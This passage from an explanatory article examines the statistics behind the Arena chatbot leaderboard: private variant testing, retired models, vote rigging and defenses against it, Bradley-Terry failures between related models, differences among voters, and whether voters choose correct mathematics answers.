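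The paper also compares the highest share of a single day's battles that any of a developer's models reached, which was 34% for Google and OpenAI and 3% for the nonprofit Allen AI. A developer with more models has more chances of a high daily figure, so this comparison has its own selection effect, but the difference is too large to be chance. On their peak days, Google's busiest model appeared in 52 of the 152 battles collected and Allen AI's in 6 of 175.

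Arena answered that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to improve visitors' experience. Extra battles don't raise a model's expected score, but they make the score more precise and give the model's developer more prompts to learn from. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could usually request only 20% of the data on those models.

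Old prompts are useful because visitors often repeat them. Cohere had received 197,217 single-turn conversations from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates reduced the number of prompts by 20% on average, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. Since July 2025, LMArena has capped how many copies of the most frequent prompts it keeps, which removes about 10% of all votes.

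To measure the benefit of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
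| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena rightly pointed out that an AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't show that a model's Arena score would rise as much. Still, wins more than doubled while MMLU scores fell slightly, which suggests that the models learned what kind of answer wins on Arena-like prompts without gaining general knowledge.

### Retired models and changing prompts

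Arena regularly stops using older models in battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from battles in March and April 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% of the open-weight models, 89% of the open-source models and 80% of the proprietary ones. With about 120 open and 120 proprietary models, a gap of eight or nine percentage points could be due to chance.

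Retiring a model can bias the scores of the remaining models if the prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Suppose there are three models, A, B and R, and two periods with different kinds of prompts. In the first period, A is 60 points better than both B and R. In the second, B is 60 points better than A. Every pair of active models has the same number of battles in each period.

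Averaged over both periods, A and B are equally good, and if all three models stay active, the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores. But if R retires after the first period, A leads B by about 12 points. The direct battles between A and B still cancel out, but their battles against R all come from the period when A was better.

Arena gives frequent pairings less weight, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If every pair in the example gets the same total weight, the direct battles between A and B count for less and A's false lead grows to about 20 points. Fitting each category separately helps when the mix of categories changes, because an increase in coding prompts doesn't affect the mathematics ranking. It doesn't help if the mathematics prompts themselves change, such as by getting harder.

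Singh and colleagues demonstrated the same bias in a simulation with four models and two tasks, in which retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking. But one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and only 20% on the second, a much larger reversal than one would expect between most real models. The simulation therefore shows that the bias is possible, but it doesn't measure how large the bias is on Arena.

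"The Leaderboard Illusion" also warned that retiring models could leave groups of models with no battles between them, making it impossible to put all the models on one scale. The paper showed this only in a simulation with seven models. Arena's fit still includes old battles against retired models, which helps keep older and newer models connected.

### Deliberately cast votes

Some people may also vote dishonestly to help or harm a particular model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested this offline with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that a few hundred added votes were enough to improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) also ran simulations on past votes to estimate how many dishonest votes would move a model up or down by a given number of places.

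A few hundred votes can change a model's rank because neighboring models often have nearly equal scores. If a model has 20,000 votes, 300 undeserved wins against equally strong opponents raise its score by about 5 points. That is usually within the margin of error, but it can be enough to pass a neighbor. The effect is larger in categories with fewer votes.

In May 2025, LMArena said its defenses included bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a delay before publication to allow manual checks. It has since strengthened its filter for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity, and this filter flags less than 4% of votes. In September 2025, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, and in January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently.

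These defenses make manipulation harder, but how much harder is unclear. The vote-rigging study tested several defenses and concluded that stronger ones were needed. LMArena's changelog gives no detection rate for the new filter. The earlier method caught only about half of the abnormal visitors in a small test, and people who deliberately imitate normal voters are probably harder to detect.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

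Arena's current policy addresses some of these problems.

| Practice | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing several private variants | Allowed, but not explicitly in the policy | Explicitly allowed, with no published limit |
| Scores of unreleased variants | Shared only with the developer | Shared only with the developer |
| Scores based on votes from before release | No special label | "Preliminary" until there are enough fresh votes |
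| Score published before the model's release | No explicit ban on custom versions | Developer must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical |
| Retired models | Incomplete list | Public list |

The rule that the released model must be identical to the tested one is the clearest response to the Maverick episode. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can be retested. The developer must also make the model public within two weeks of the score's publication and keep it available for at least 30 days.

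Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to limit how many a company can test, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither, so a developer can still choose the best of many scores. Luck may now inflate that best score even more, because Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes. In May 2025, LMArena required 3,000, or fewer if the confidence interval was already narrow enough. If a developer tests 27 equally strong variants, the best score is expected to overstate their strength by 13 points after 3,000 votes each and by 22 points after 1,000.

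Companies that test models privately still get data as well as scores, because Arena shares conversations with them to help improve unreleased models. Public access to data seems to have become more limited. In May 2025, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind its public rankings from July 1, so that anyone could reproduce the rankings. Arena now promises to share only "portions" of the data, which outsiders can use to check the method but not to fully reproduce the current rankings.

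## Related models and differing voters: where one score per model fails

A company that tests several variants of a model usually wants to know how often the new version would beat the old one. It can estimate this from their Arena scores, because the Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between two scores into a probability of winning. The estimate is accurate only if one score per model can describe the votes. That assumption may not hold on Arena, because many of its models are near-copies of each other and its visitors want different things.

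### The product rule

With one score per model, log-odds add along a chain, so if A leads B by 50 Arena points and B leads C by 70, A must lead C by 120. This rule makes it possible to rank many models from sparse votes, but votes can contradict its predictions.

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu described a case where giving each option a single score should fail to predict people's choices. Someone choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music compares the few details that differ, so the slightly better recording wins most of the time. Choosing between either recording and a very different piece is a matter of taste, so the results are closer to even. The gap between the two recordings then looks larger when they are compared directly than when each is compared with other music.

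Thurstone's 1927 model of comparison offers one explanation. A voter's impression of an answer is the model's score plus a chance deviation, for instance because the prompt happens to concern a topic the model handles badly. Two versions of one model tend to have the same bad luck on the same prompt, and it cancels when they meet. With less noise in the comparison, the same gap in score decides more battles. A multiplier k on the score gap expresses this:

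log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j)

The Bradley-Terry model sets k to 1 for every pair. If the deviations of two related models have correlation ρ and those of unrelated models are uncorrelated, k for the related pair is approximately 1/√(1 − ρ).

### Near-copies on Arena

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, estimated k from 1,799,991 Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They labeled each pair of models by family relation before using any votes. They jointly fitted the scores and one multiplier for each relation, using the 2,650 pairs that had at least 50 decisive votes. Unrelated pairs had k = 1 by definition. They repeated the analysis on Arena's 2025 release, which has newer models and one-thirteenth as many votes.

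| Relation | Example | k in 2023–24 (95% interval) | k in 2025 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 of March and June 2023 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) |
| Sizes of one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) |
| Generations from one lab | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |

At k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. The multiplier is larger for more closely related models, as the theory predicts.

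The 2025 results are weaker. None of the three intervals lies clearly above 1. However, a joint test on a slightly larger set of pairs gives p = 0.004, so chance alone would rarely produce multipliers this far from 1. The 2025 votes are therefore evidence that the effect exists, but its size remains very uncertain.

Meta's Llama 3 70B and 8B models are a good example because they met so often. The 70B model won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%. Sampling noise in the direct votes can't explain the difference, since their standard error is about half a percentage point. In log-odds, the direct result is ln(0.647/0.353) = 0.606, or 105 Arena points, and the indirect result is ln(0.603/0.397) = 0.418, or 73 points. The ratio is 1.45, somewhat above the average of 1.26 for models of different sizes. Multiplying the indirect log-odds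 by that average would raise the prediction from 60.3% to 62.9%, which removes more than half of the error.

Bakshi and colleagues also compared direct and indirect results for many pairs at once, without fitting a multiplier. For unrelated models, direct gaps were on average 0.99 times the indirect ones, so the product rule holds well for them. For models from the same lab, the ratio was 1.28 between versions, 1.23 between sizes and 1.10 for other pairs.

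Timing doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Arena shows new models heavily after launch, often against their predecessors, but the multipliers were still 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13 when every model had a separate score for each week. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

Related models also tie more often, in 44% of votes between versions compared with 35% between unrelated models. If the fit counts each tie as half a win, the extra ties bring related models' scores closer together, which partly offsets the effect and lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

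Correcting for family relations barely changes the order of the models, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated ones. Scores change by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most. No model moves by more than three places, and no two related models swap. The ranking is therefore more reliable here than the odds implied by the scores. On 2024 votes that Bakshi and colleagues kept out of the fit, the Bradley-Terry log-odds between related models were about 9% too close to zero.

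Category rankings have the same flaw. The three multipliers were 1.32, 1.12 and 1.08 on coding prompts and 1.35, 1.29 and 1.12 on other prompts. When Bakshi and colleagues gave each model a separate score for each of 20 topics in the 2025 release, the multipliers rose to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24.

The cause of this effect is less clear. In the 2025 release, similar wording in two models' answers predicts one-sided votes so well that family labels add almost nothing to the prediction, but in an older release the labels still add information. The same pattern would also arise if voters disagreed about qualities that a whole family shares.

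In an invented example, all voters consider version A 100 points better than version B. Both versions share a style that adds 200 points for the half of voters who like it and subtracts 200 for the half who dislike it. B is otherwise equal to an outside model O. Against B, the style cancels out and A wins 64% of the time. Against O, A wins 85% of the time with voters who like the style and 36% with those who don't, or 60% overall, while B wins 50%. From the results against O, one would therefore expect A to beat B only 60% of the time. Disagreement among voters alone produces this gap, and the figures nearly match those for Llama 3.

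### How much voters disagree

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how voters' preferences differ, using 128,317 English-language Arena battles. Its model gives each voter separate weights for an answer's accuracy, length, formatting and other features. The average voter slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% prefer one without. The paper also estimates that 46% of voters dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter answers.

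The model also estimates that 16% of voters give no weight to accuracy, as scored by an AI judge. This estimate is uncertain because it assumes that no voters prefer less accurate answers, and the data fit equally well if 10% of voters have a mild preference for them. The AI judge's mistakes may also account for some of the variation among voters.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated users with these tastes and had them choose among ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but 53% of the simulated users had a different favorite. If every user always got their own favorite, those models would win 55% of battles against Gemini. The 47% of users whose favorite is Gemini would see no change, so the rest must prefer their favorite to Gemini about 59% of the time. That is a lead of roughly 65 points, more than three times the gap between first and fourth place on Arena's overall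 ranking in mid-November 2026.

Category rankings mostly hide these differences because they group votes by prompt, not by voter. For each prompt, a simulated service picked whichever of ten models' answers the average user would prefer, and it won 54% of the time against Gemini. Also taking the individual user's tastes into account raised that to 65%. Some of that gain comes from having ten answers to choose from, since picking among ten Gemini answers based on the user's tastes won 61%.

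The statistical model behind these results treats every battle as coming from a new person. Someone who prefers an answer with a table on Monday and one without a table on Tuesday is therefore counted as two people with opposite tastes. Some of the measured disagreement could come from people changing their preferences in this way, in which case fewer than 53% of people would have a lasting favorite other than Gemini.

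Following individual voters would settle this, but few have cast enough votes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed separate rankings for 115 Arena users with at least 25 battles each. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was 0.43 using Elo scores and 0.04 using Bradley-Terry scores, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the overall ranking fails most users.

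Noise could explain most of this. The users had an average of 59 prompts for 20 models, or about six battles per model, so each win rate has a standard error of 20 percentage points. If everyone had the same tastes and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation would be only about 0.6, and lower for people with fewer votes. Different tastes also can't explain why two methods give 0.43 and 0.04 on the same votes. With so few battles, many Bradley-Terry scores are extreme or infinite.

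Better evidence comes from a study that recruited its voters and recorded their demographics. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report judgments on 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. All three work at Prolific, which recruits research participants and so benefits if results depend on who is sampled. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

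The age differences are probably not due mainly to chance, since the same analysis found about half as much movement in the rankings by ethnicity and politics. But many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a shift of three places among them may reflect only a small change in score.

### A ranking that depends on who turns up

If groups of voters disagree, a pooled ranking depends on how many people from each group vote. In an invented mathematics category, the voters are students, who want every step explained, and engineers, who want the result. The students' scores are 100 for model A, 60 for C and 0 for B. The engineers' scores are 100 for B, 60 for C and 0 for A. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and every pair of models has the same number of battles.

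| Share of students among voters | A beats B | A beats C | C beats B | Pooled ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 51% | 54% | A, C, B |
| 50% | 50% | 49% | 51% | C, then A and B level |
| 30% | 44% | 46% | 49% | B, C, A |

Any of the three models can rank first depending on the mix of voters, even if the models and each voter's preferences stay the same. When students make up 70% of voters, A leads C by about 10 points. A million direct votes between A and C would reduce the margin of error to less than one point, but the lead would still disappear if the students' share fell to half at the end of term.

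Language is one real division of this kind. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, 2026) split Arena votes by prompt language and looked for pairs of models on which the groups disagreed. For the five most disputed pairs, two groups drawn at random, with larger groups proportionally more likely to be drawn, preferred opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. The division was mostly between English and languages such as Chinese, Polish and Russian. Because these pairs were picked as the most disputed of many, chance has probably exaggerated the percentages.

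Weighting votes can correct for uneven turnout if each voter's group is known. If students cast 70% of the votes and engineers 30%, but each group makes up half of the people who will use the ranking, each student's vote should count 0.71 times and each engineer's 1.67 times. Petrova and colleagues did this with census figures for age, ethnicity and politics. Census weights suit a ranking for the general public, but the people who ask a chatbot about mathematics may be a different mix. Outsiders can't weight Arena's votes this way because, as Khalaf and colleagues note, the prompt's language is the only group label in the public data.

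Even a correctly weighted ranking can leave a large group without a model it likes near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of voters rank them from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. In another, opinions are more mixed, and everyone's favorite is a, b or c. In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model in each pair wins 60% of the votes, so the Bradley-Terry model produces the same ranking for both. The top three models include every voter's favorite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of voters like least.

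To see whether this could matter on Arena, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users whose preferences clustered around the rankings for 20 prompt categories in the 2025 release. In one setting, more than a quarter of these users preferred the same lower-ranked model to each of the top four models in the Bradley-Terry ranking. Because these users differed by task, separate category rankings would help many of them, but not people who disagree about the same task.

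### New voters or repeated votes

A vote shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that repeating a comparison many times would reveal the strength of one person's preference, because people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. With a single vote from each of many unlabeled people, nobody can tell strong preferences from weak ones.

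For example, if 60% of voters prefer A by 300 points, 40% prefer B by 500, and everyone votes once, A wins 53% of the votes. But B is ahead by 20 points on average, because 0.4 × 500 is more than 0.6 × 300. The two results differ because the chance of winning levels off near 100%, so a very strong preference yields few more votes than a fairly strong one. A would also win 53% of the votes if everyone preferred it by 21 points, but then it would be ahead on average too. Asking each person twice would distinguish the two populations, because 81% of people in the divided one would choose the same model both times, compared with 50% in the uniform one.

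Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many repeated comparisons such a ranking needs. They assume that user i gets a utility u_i(t, m), between 0 and 1, from language model m on task t. A context is one user paired with one task. Within a context, votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each language model's score equal to a constant β times its utility. The larger β is, the more reliably votes favor the language model with the higher utility.

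The platform samples n contexts and collects d votes on the same pair of models in each. The aim is to rank the models by average utility over users and tasks. Δ is the smallest gap between any two of those averages.

Their main result is that d must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), and that this many repeats is enough. With fewer repeats, no number of new contexts can guarantee the right ranking. This is because, if someone chooses A with probability p, the probability of any particular outcome of d votes is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. The votes therefore determine only the population averages of p, p², ..., p^d. Strength of preference is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), which no polynomial matches exactly, so two populations can agree on all d averages and still have opposite rankings.

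Polynomials approximate that logarithm more closely as their degree rises. If nobody's preference is stronger than 9 to 1, each further repeat roughly halves the largest gap that can go undetected. The number of contexts needed grows much faster, roughly in proportion to 1/Δ². Aiyer and Shao also give a method that draws a random number of repeats for each context. It still occasionally needs many repeats for a single context, but in simulations with five models it used between 1 and 2.24 votes per context on average.

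The result requires β to be known and the same for everyone, but a careless voter with a strong preference can vote just like a careful voter with a weak one. It also requires repeated votes to be independent, but someone who remembers their last answer may give it again.

Arena has very few repeats of this kind. By January 2024 it had gathered 240,000 votes, only 2.7 per user, and a person's votes usually concern different prompts and different models. Arena can therefore estimate which model wins more votes, but not which one gives people more value on average. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether average value is the better goal. One advantage of ranking by votes is that a minority with very strong feelings can't outweigh everyone else.

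### Which failures more votes would cure

| Problem | Effect of more votes of the usual kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error | Shrinks with the square root of the number of votes | More votes |
| Odds between related models | Error remains | Direct battles between those models |
| Unrepresentative mix of voters | Error remains | Group labels, with weights or separate rankings |
| Unknown strength of preference | Remains unknown | Repeated votes by the same people on the same task |

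Direct battles are the easiest of these remedies to arrange. Bakshi and colleagues simulated a company that wants to know how often its new model beats a related older one, assuming their fitted multipliers were correct. With 3,000 votes spread over unrelated opponents, the estimated win rate was typically off by 2.7 percentage points, and 2.5 points of error would remain however many votes were collected. With direct decisive votes, the error was 3 points after about 260 votes and 0.9 points after 3,000.

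Ranking models within a category requires those direct votes to come from that category. On Arena in November 2026, 7.9% of prompts were mathematics. At that rate, collecting 260 direct mathematics votes on two models takes about 3,300 decisive votes between them across all categories.

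## Mathematics: whether voters choose the correct answer

Unlike most Arena prompts, many mathematics prompts have answers that can be checked, so researchers can tell whether a voter chose well. Jung and colleagues checked the answers in the battles that LMArena released from April to July 2025 and compared them with the votes. When exactly one answer was correct, voters picked it about three quarters of the time. In two thirds of the battles, both answers were correct, so those votes must have depended on something other than correctness.

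### Grading both answers

Jung and colleagues started with the 2,773 of 8,035 mathematics prompts that have a well-defined answer. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to grade both answers in each battle as right or wrong, and kept only the 2,143 battles on which the two models' grades matched.

| Answers | Share of battles | Approximate number | What voters did |
|---|---|---|---|
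| Both right | 67% | 1,440 | Named a winner 56% of the time |
| One right, one wrong | 23% | 490 | Picked the right answer 74% of the time |
| Both wrong | 10% | 210 | Not reported |

Voters chose the correct answer in 74% of about 490 battles, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points, so they clearly did better than chance. Their mistakes included problems with complicated formulas and calculations of discounts, taxes and square roots, where a wrong number can look like a right one. Some voters may have picked the correct answer because it was better explained, without checking it, since a model that gets a problem right may also explain it better.

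The grades may be unreliable because the graders had no answer key. They also saw both answers together, so when two models made the same mistake, the graders could have taken the agreement as evidence that the answer was correct. Random grading errors would make voters look less accurate than they are. If the other 26% of votes all went to wrong answers, and the graders mixed up the right and wrong answers in 5% of these battles, the true share of votes for the correct answer would be about 77%, rather than 74%.

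Leaving out the 630 battles on which the graders disagreed probably has the opposite effect and raises the 74% figure, because those problems are likely to be harder for voters too. If half of those battles had exactly one right answer and voters picked it 60% of the time, including them would lower the figure to 69%.

### Ties and the correlation of 0.71

Jung and colleagues don't say whether the other 26% of votes all went to wrong answers or include ties. The wording suggests that ties are included, since the 56% for battles with two right answers counts ties in the total, and they say so when they leave ties out elsewhere. But they mention "incorrect selections", so wrong answers must have won some of these battles.

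They also report a rank correlation of 0.71 between correctness and human preference, but don't say exactly what they correlated. It can't be the correlation between votes and correctness across all 2,143 battles, because in 77% of them neither answer was more correct, yet voters often named a winner. Those votes alone would keep the correlation below about 0.5, even if voters never chose a wrong answer over a right one.

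If the correlation of 0.71 covers only battles in which one answer was right and the other wrong, it implies that about 9% of those votes went to the wrong answer and 17% were ties. More likely, it relates the models' accuracy to their success in the votes, since the paper also ranks models by accuracy. In that case, it is weak evidence about models with similar accuracy, because the average model has only about 80 graded answers, which gives an accuracy of 80% a margin of error of 9 points. Much of the correlation could come from the difference between the strong and weak models of 2025.

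Other Arena data suggest that 74% is a reasonable figure. Fradkin and colleagues had an AI judge score answers on all topics for accuracy from 0 to 10. Voters notice large errors much more reliably than small ones. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the average voter prefers a perfect answer to an otherwise similar one 57% of the time if the other answer scored 7, 68% if it scored 4, and 87% if it scored 2.

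### How votes dilute a lead in accuracy

Suppose model A answers 95% of problems correctly and model B answers 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 battles, A alone is right in 9.5, B alone in 4.5, and both in 85.5. If every vote that misses the right answer goes to the wrong one, A's lead from correctness is

(9.5 − 4.5) × (0.74 − 0.26) = 2.4 votes per 100 battles

When both models are right, voters pick a winner in 56% of the 85.5 battles, or about 48. If they prefer B's style by 53 to 47, B gains a net 2.9 votes. B therefore finishes 0.5 votes ahead, a lead of about 3 Arena points, although it makes twice as many mistakes as A.

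If the other 26% are all ties, A's lead from correctness is 5 × 0.74, or 3.7 votes. A then stays ahead by 0.8 votes, or about 5 Arena points. The true result is probably between these two cases.

The 53-to-47 preference is invented but not unusually strong. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the average voter prefers an answer with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, and an answer one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. In the example, a 52.5-to-47.5 preference is enough to cancel A's lead if the 26% are wrong picks, and a 54-to-46 preference is enough if they are ties.

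The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of models. Where it gives a range, the first figure is the result if the 26% count as wrong picks, and the second if they count as ties.

| Accuracy of A and B | A's lead from correctness, per 100 battles | B's lead from style | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 9.6 to 14.8 | 1.6 | A ahead by 8.0 to 13.2 |
| 65% and 60% | 2.4 to 3.7 | 1.3 | A ahead by 1.1 to 2.4 |
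| 95% and 90% | 2.4 to 3.7 | 2.9 | B ahead by 0.5, or A by 0.8 |
| 99% and 98% | 0.5 to 0.7 | 3.3 | B ahead by 2.8 to 2.5 |

A's lead from correctness depends only on the gap in accuracy, so a five-point gap produces the same lead in votes whether the models are weak or strong. Style seems to matter less in the second row because both models are right less often, but this assumes that style affects votes only when both are right. If the voters who picked wrong answers ignored correctness altogether and also leaned toward B's style, B would gain about two more votes and pass A in the second row too.

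Among weaker models, the more accurate one has a more reliable advantage because their accuracy can differ by 20 or 30 points. Two models that are both above 95% can't differ by more than five points.

The dilution is greater in the mathematics category as a whole, because only 35% of its prompts had a definite answer. A's lead of 2.4 votes per 100 battles on those prompts therefore becomes 0.8 votes per 100 across the category. Style can also affect the votes on all the other prompts.

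### What voters prefer when both answers are right

To find out why voters named a winner when both answers were right, Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 tag each answer for six traits: conciseness, elaboration, clear structure, step-by-step derivation, careful treatment of assumptions, and engagement with the user. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of traits both have divided by the number that at least one has. The overlap averaged 0.3 when voters named a winner between two right answers and 0.5 for randomly paired answers. Jung and colleagues suggest that the winners stood out for their style.

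The comparison is weaker than it looks because GPT-5.2 had to compare the two answers in each battle and mark each trait as present in one, both or neither. That encourages it to find differences, and it never compared the randomly paired answers with each other. A better test would use only pairs in which both answers were right, and compare battles that had a winner with battles that ended in a tie.

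Voters don't appear to share one preferred style either. Half of the winning answers were concise and 48% were elaborate. If voters' tastes are evenly divided, they add noise to the ranking without favoring a particular model. Taste changes the order only if more voters lean one way than the other and the models differ in that respect. Style control tries to separate out this kind of effect.

An earlier analysis also suggests that voters respond to how convincing an answer sounds. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) used scores for 12 qualities to predict votes on 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Arena. Correctness, completeness and plausibility (sounding right, whether or not the answer was true) were among the best predictors. When three of the researchers scored a sample of answers themselves, completeness and plausibility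 predicted the votes better than correctness did. But correct answers usually sound plausible too, so the two effects are hard to separate. The best models in the data, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-v1, are also now very old.

There is a good case for counting these preferences. A student who asks why dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its inverse needs an explanation they can follow, and one correct explanation can be much clearer than another. A test that checks only the final answer would score both the same, and it can't score the 65% of mathematics prompts that have no definite answer. Arena's voters also wrote the questions themselves and know what they wanted from the answers.

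The voters who put B ahead of A in the example may have good reasons. B gives five more wrong answers per 100 problems, but slightly more people like its explanations. That tradeoff might be acceptable to someone who checks the results anyway, but not to someone calculating their taxes. The ranking combines clarity and correctness in a single number, so neither person can tell from it how much accuracy they would give up.

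### MiniMax-M1

In the ranking by Jung and colleagues, MiniMax-M1 came first in mathematics with 138 wins and 30 losses, although it was fourth in accuracy. They attribute its success with voters to concise, clearly structured answers that show the derivation.

Accuracy can explain only part of that record. On average, graded answers were correct 78.5% of the time. Even if MiniMax-M1 had made no mistakes and wrong answers had never beaten right ones, accuracy would have given it a lead of at most 16 votes per 100 battles. Its actual lead was 64 per 100 decisive votes, or at least 35 per 100 battles after allowing for ties. If its opponents were about as accurate as the graded answers, more than half of its lead came from something other than correctness.

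The ranking uses raw win rates, so easy opponents could have helped MiniMax-M1, but they can't explain much of its result. An average model would need opponents about 265 Arena points below average to win 82% of its decisive votes, as MiniMax-M1 did. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 70 points, the mean score of 168 randomly drawn opponents would typically differ from the average by only about 5 points.

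Searching many models and topics for unusual results can't explain the overall record either, but the results for narrower topics are less certain. MiniMax-M1 won 95% of its battles on solving algebra problems and 92% on advanced number theory, with deviations of 5.4 and 4.2 standard errors, which implies only about 35 and 25 decisive votes. Across 400 narrow topics and 53 models, chance alone would produce a deviation as large as 4.2 standard errors somewhere about half the time. This calculation also assumes that votes are independent, but one visitor who sent a whole problem set and liked the model's layout could account for many of these wins.

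The 168 votes are good evidence that MiniMax-M1 did well on those prompts, but not that it was the best mathematics model of mid-2025, because it ranks far lower in Arena's own mathematics ranking.

### Graded tests of the same models

If voters mainly reward correct answers, Arena's mathematics ranking should resemble rankings from graded tests. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on new competition problems they are unlikely to have seen in training. Twelve of the models it tested are also in Arena's mathematics ranking of November 2026.

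| Model | Accuracy in competitions | Arena mathematics rank, of 410 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 91% | 109 |
| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning) | 91% | 151 |
| Grok 4 | 90% | 125 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 89% | 197 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (thinking) | 88% | 135 |
| GPT-5 mini (high) | 87% | 159 |
| GLM-4.5 | 84% | 150 |
| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 80% | 234 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 104 |
| GPT-5 nano (high) | 78% | 225 |
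| GLM-4.5-Air | 78% | 193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 77% | 75 |

The two orders are almost unrelated in this sample, with a rank correlation of 0.08, but with only 12 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. Some of the competition ranks are also uncertain, because the accuracies fall within a narrow range and have margins of error of two to four points.

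Most of the disagreement comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have the best Arena ranks of the twelve models but are among the least accurate on competition problems. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.68. Dropping models after seeing the results exaggerates the agreement, but it still shows that the two rankings partly agree.

Much of the gap may arise because Arena visitors ask different questions from those in the competitions. A model that solves 77% of competition problems and one that solves 91% might both get nearly all of the visitors' problems right, and voters would then choose more often by style. The settings may differ too, since Arena doesn't list the reasoning effort for the two gpt-oss models. The comparison therefore doesn't show that voters often chose wrong answers. But the Arena ranking is a poor guide to choosing a model for competition problems,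 since it puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than 120 places ahead of the more accurate gpt-oss-120b.

Competition results agree better with one another. *MathArena* reports rank correlations above 0.8 between the results of three American competitions. These correlations may cover a wider range of models than the twelve in the table, which would make high values easier to reach.

Arena and graded tests agree on some large differences between models. FrontierMath is a test of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier in 2026, while Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% early that year. On Arena, Fable 5 ranks fifth in mathematics and the better-ranked version of Opus 4.5 ranks 56th. Both put Fable 5 ahead, but readers couldn't infer such a large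 difference in ability from the ranks alone.

### Errors that voters can't see

As models improve, fewer battles have one right and one wrong answer, and such battles are already uncommon on easier problems. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 93% to 98% for ten models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school competition, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are both older than the current Arena leaders, each solved 29 of 30 problems.

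The top 15 models in Arena's mathematics ranking are within 33 points of one another. If all of them solve at least 95% of visitors' problems that have a definite answer, their accuracy on those problems differs by at most 5 percentage points. At the voting rates from 2025, that difference would produce a gap of only 14 to 23 points on those problems, and less in the whole category. The rest of the spread would have to come from chance, style or the prompts without definite answers. GLM-5.3-Flash, which costs about one cent per task, ranks 11th, 4 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but that gap is far too small to show which model is better at mathematics.

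Voters may respond by asking harder questions, but then they will also find the answers harder to judge. A long proof with one invalid step could easily beat a shorter, correct one. If voters picked the right answer over a wrong one 55% of the time, a five-point lead in accuracy would give a model a net gain of only half a vote per 100 battles.

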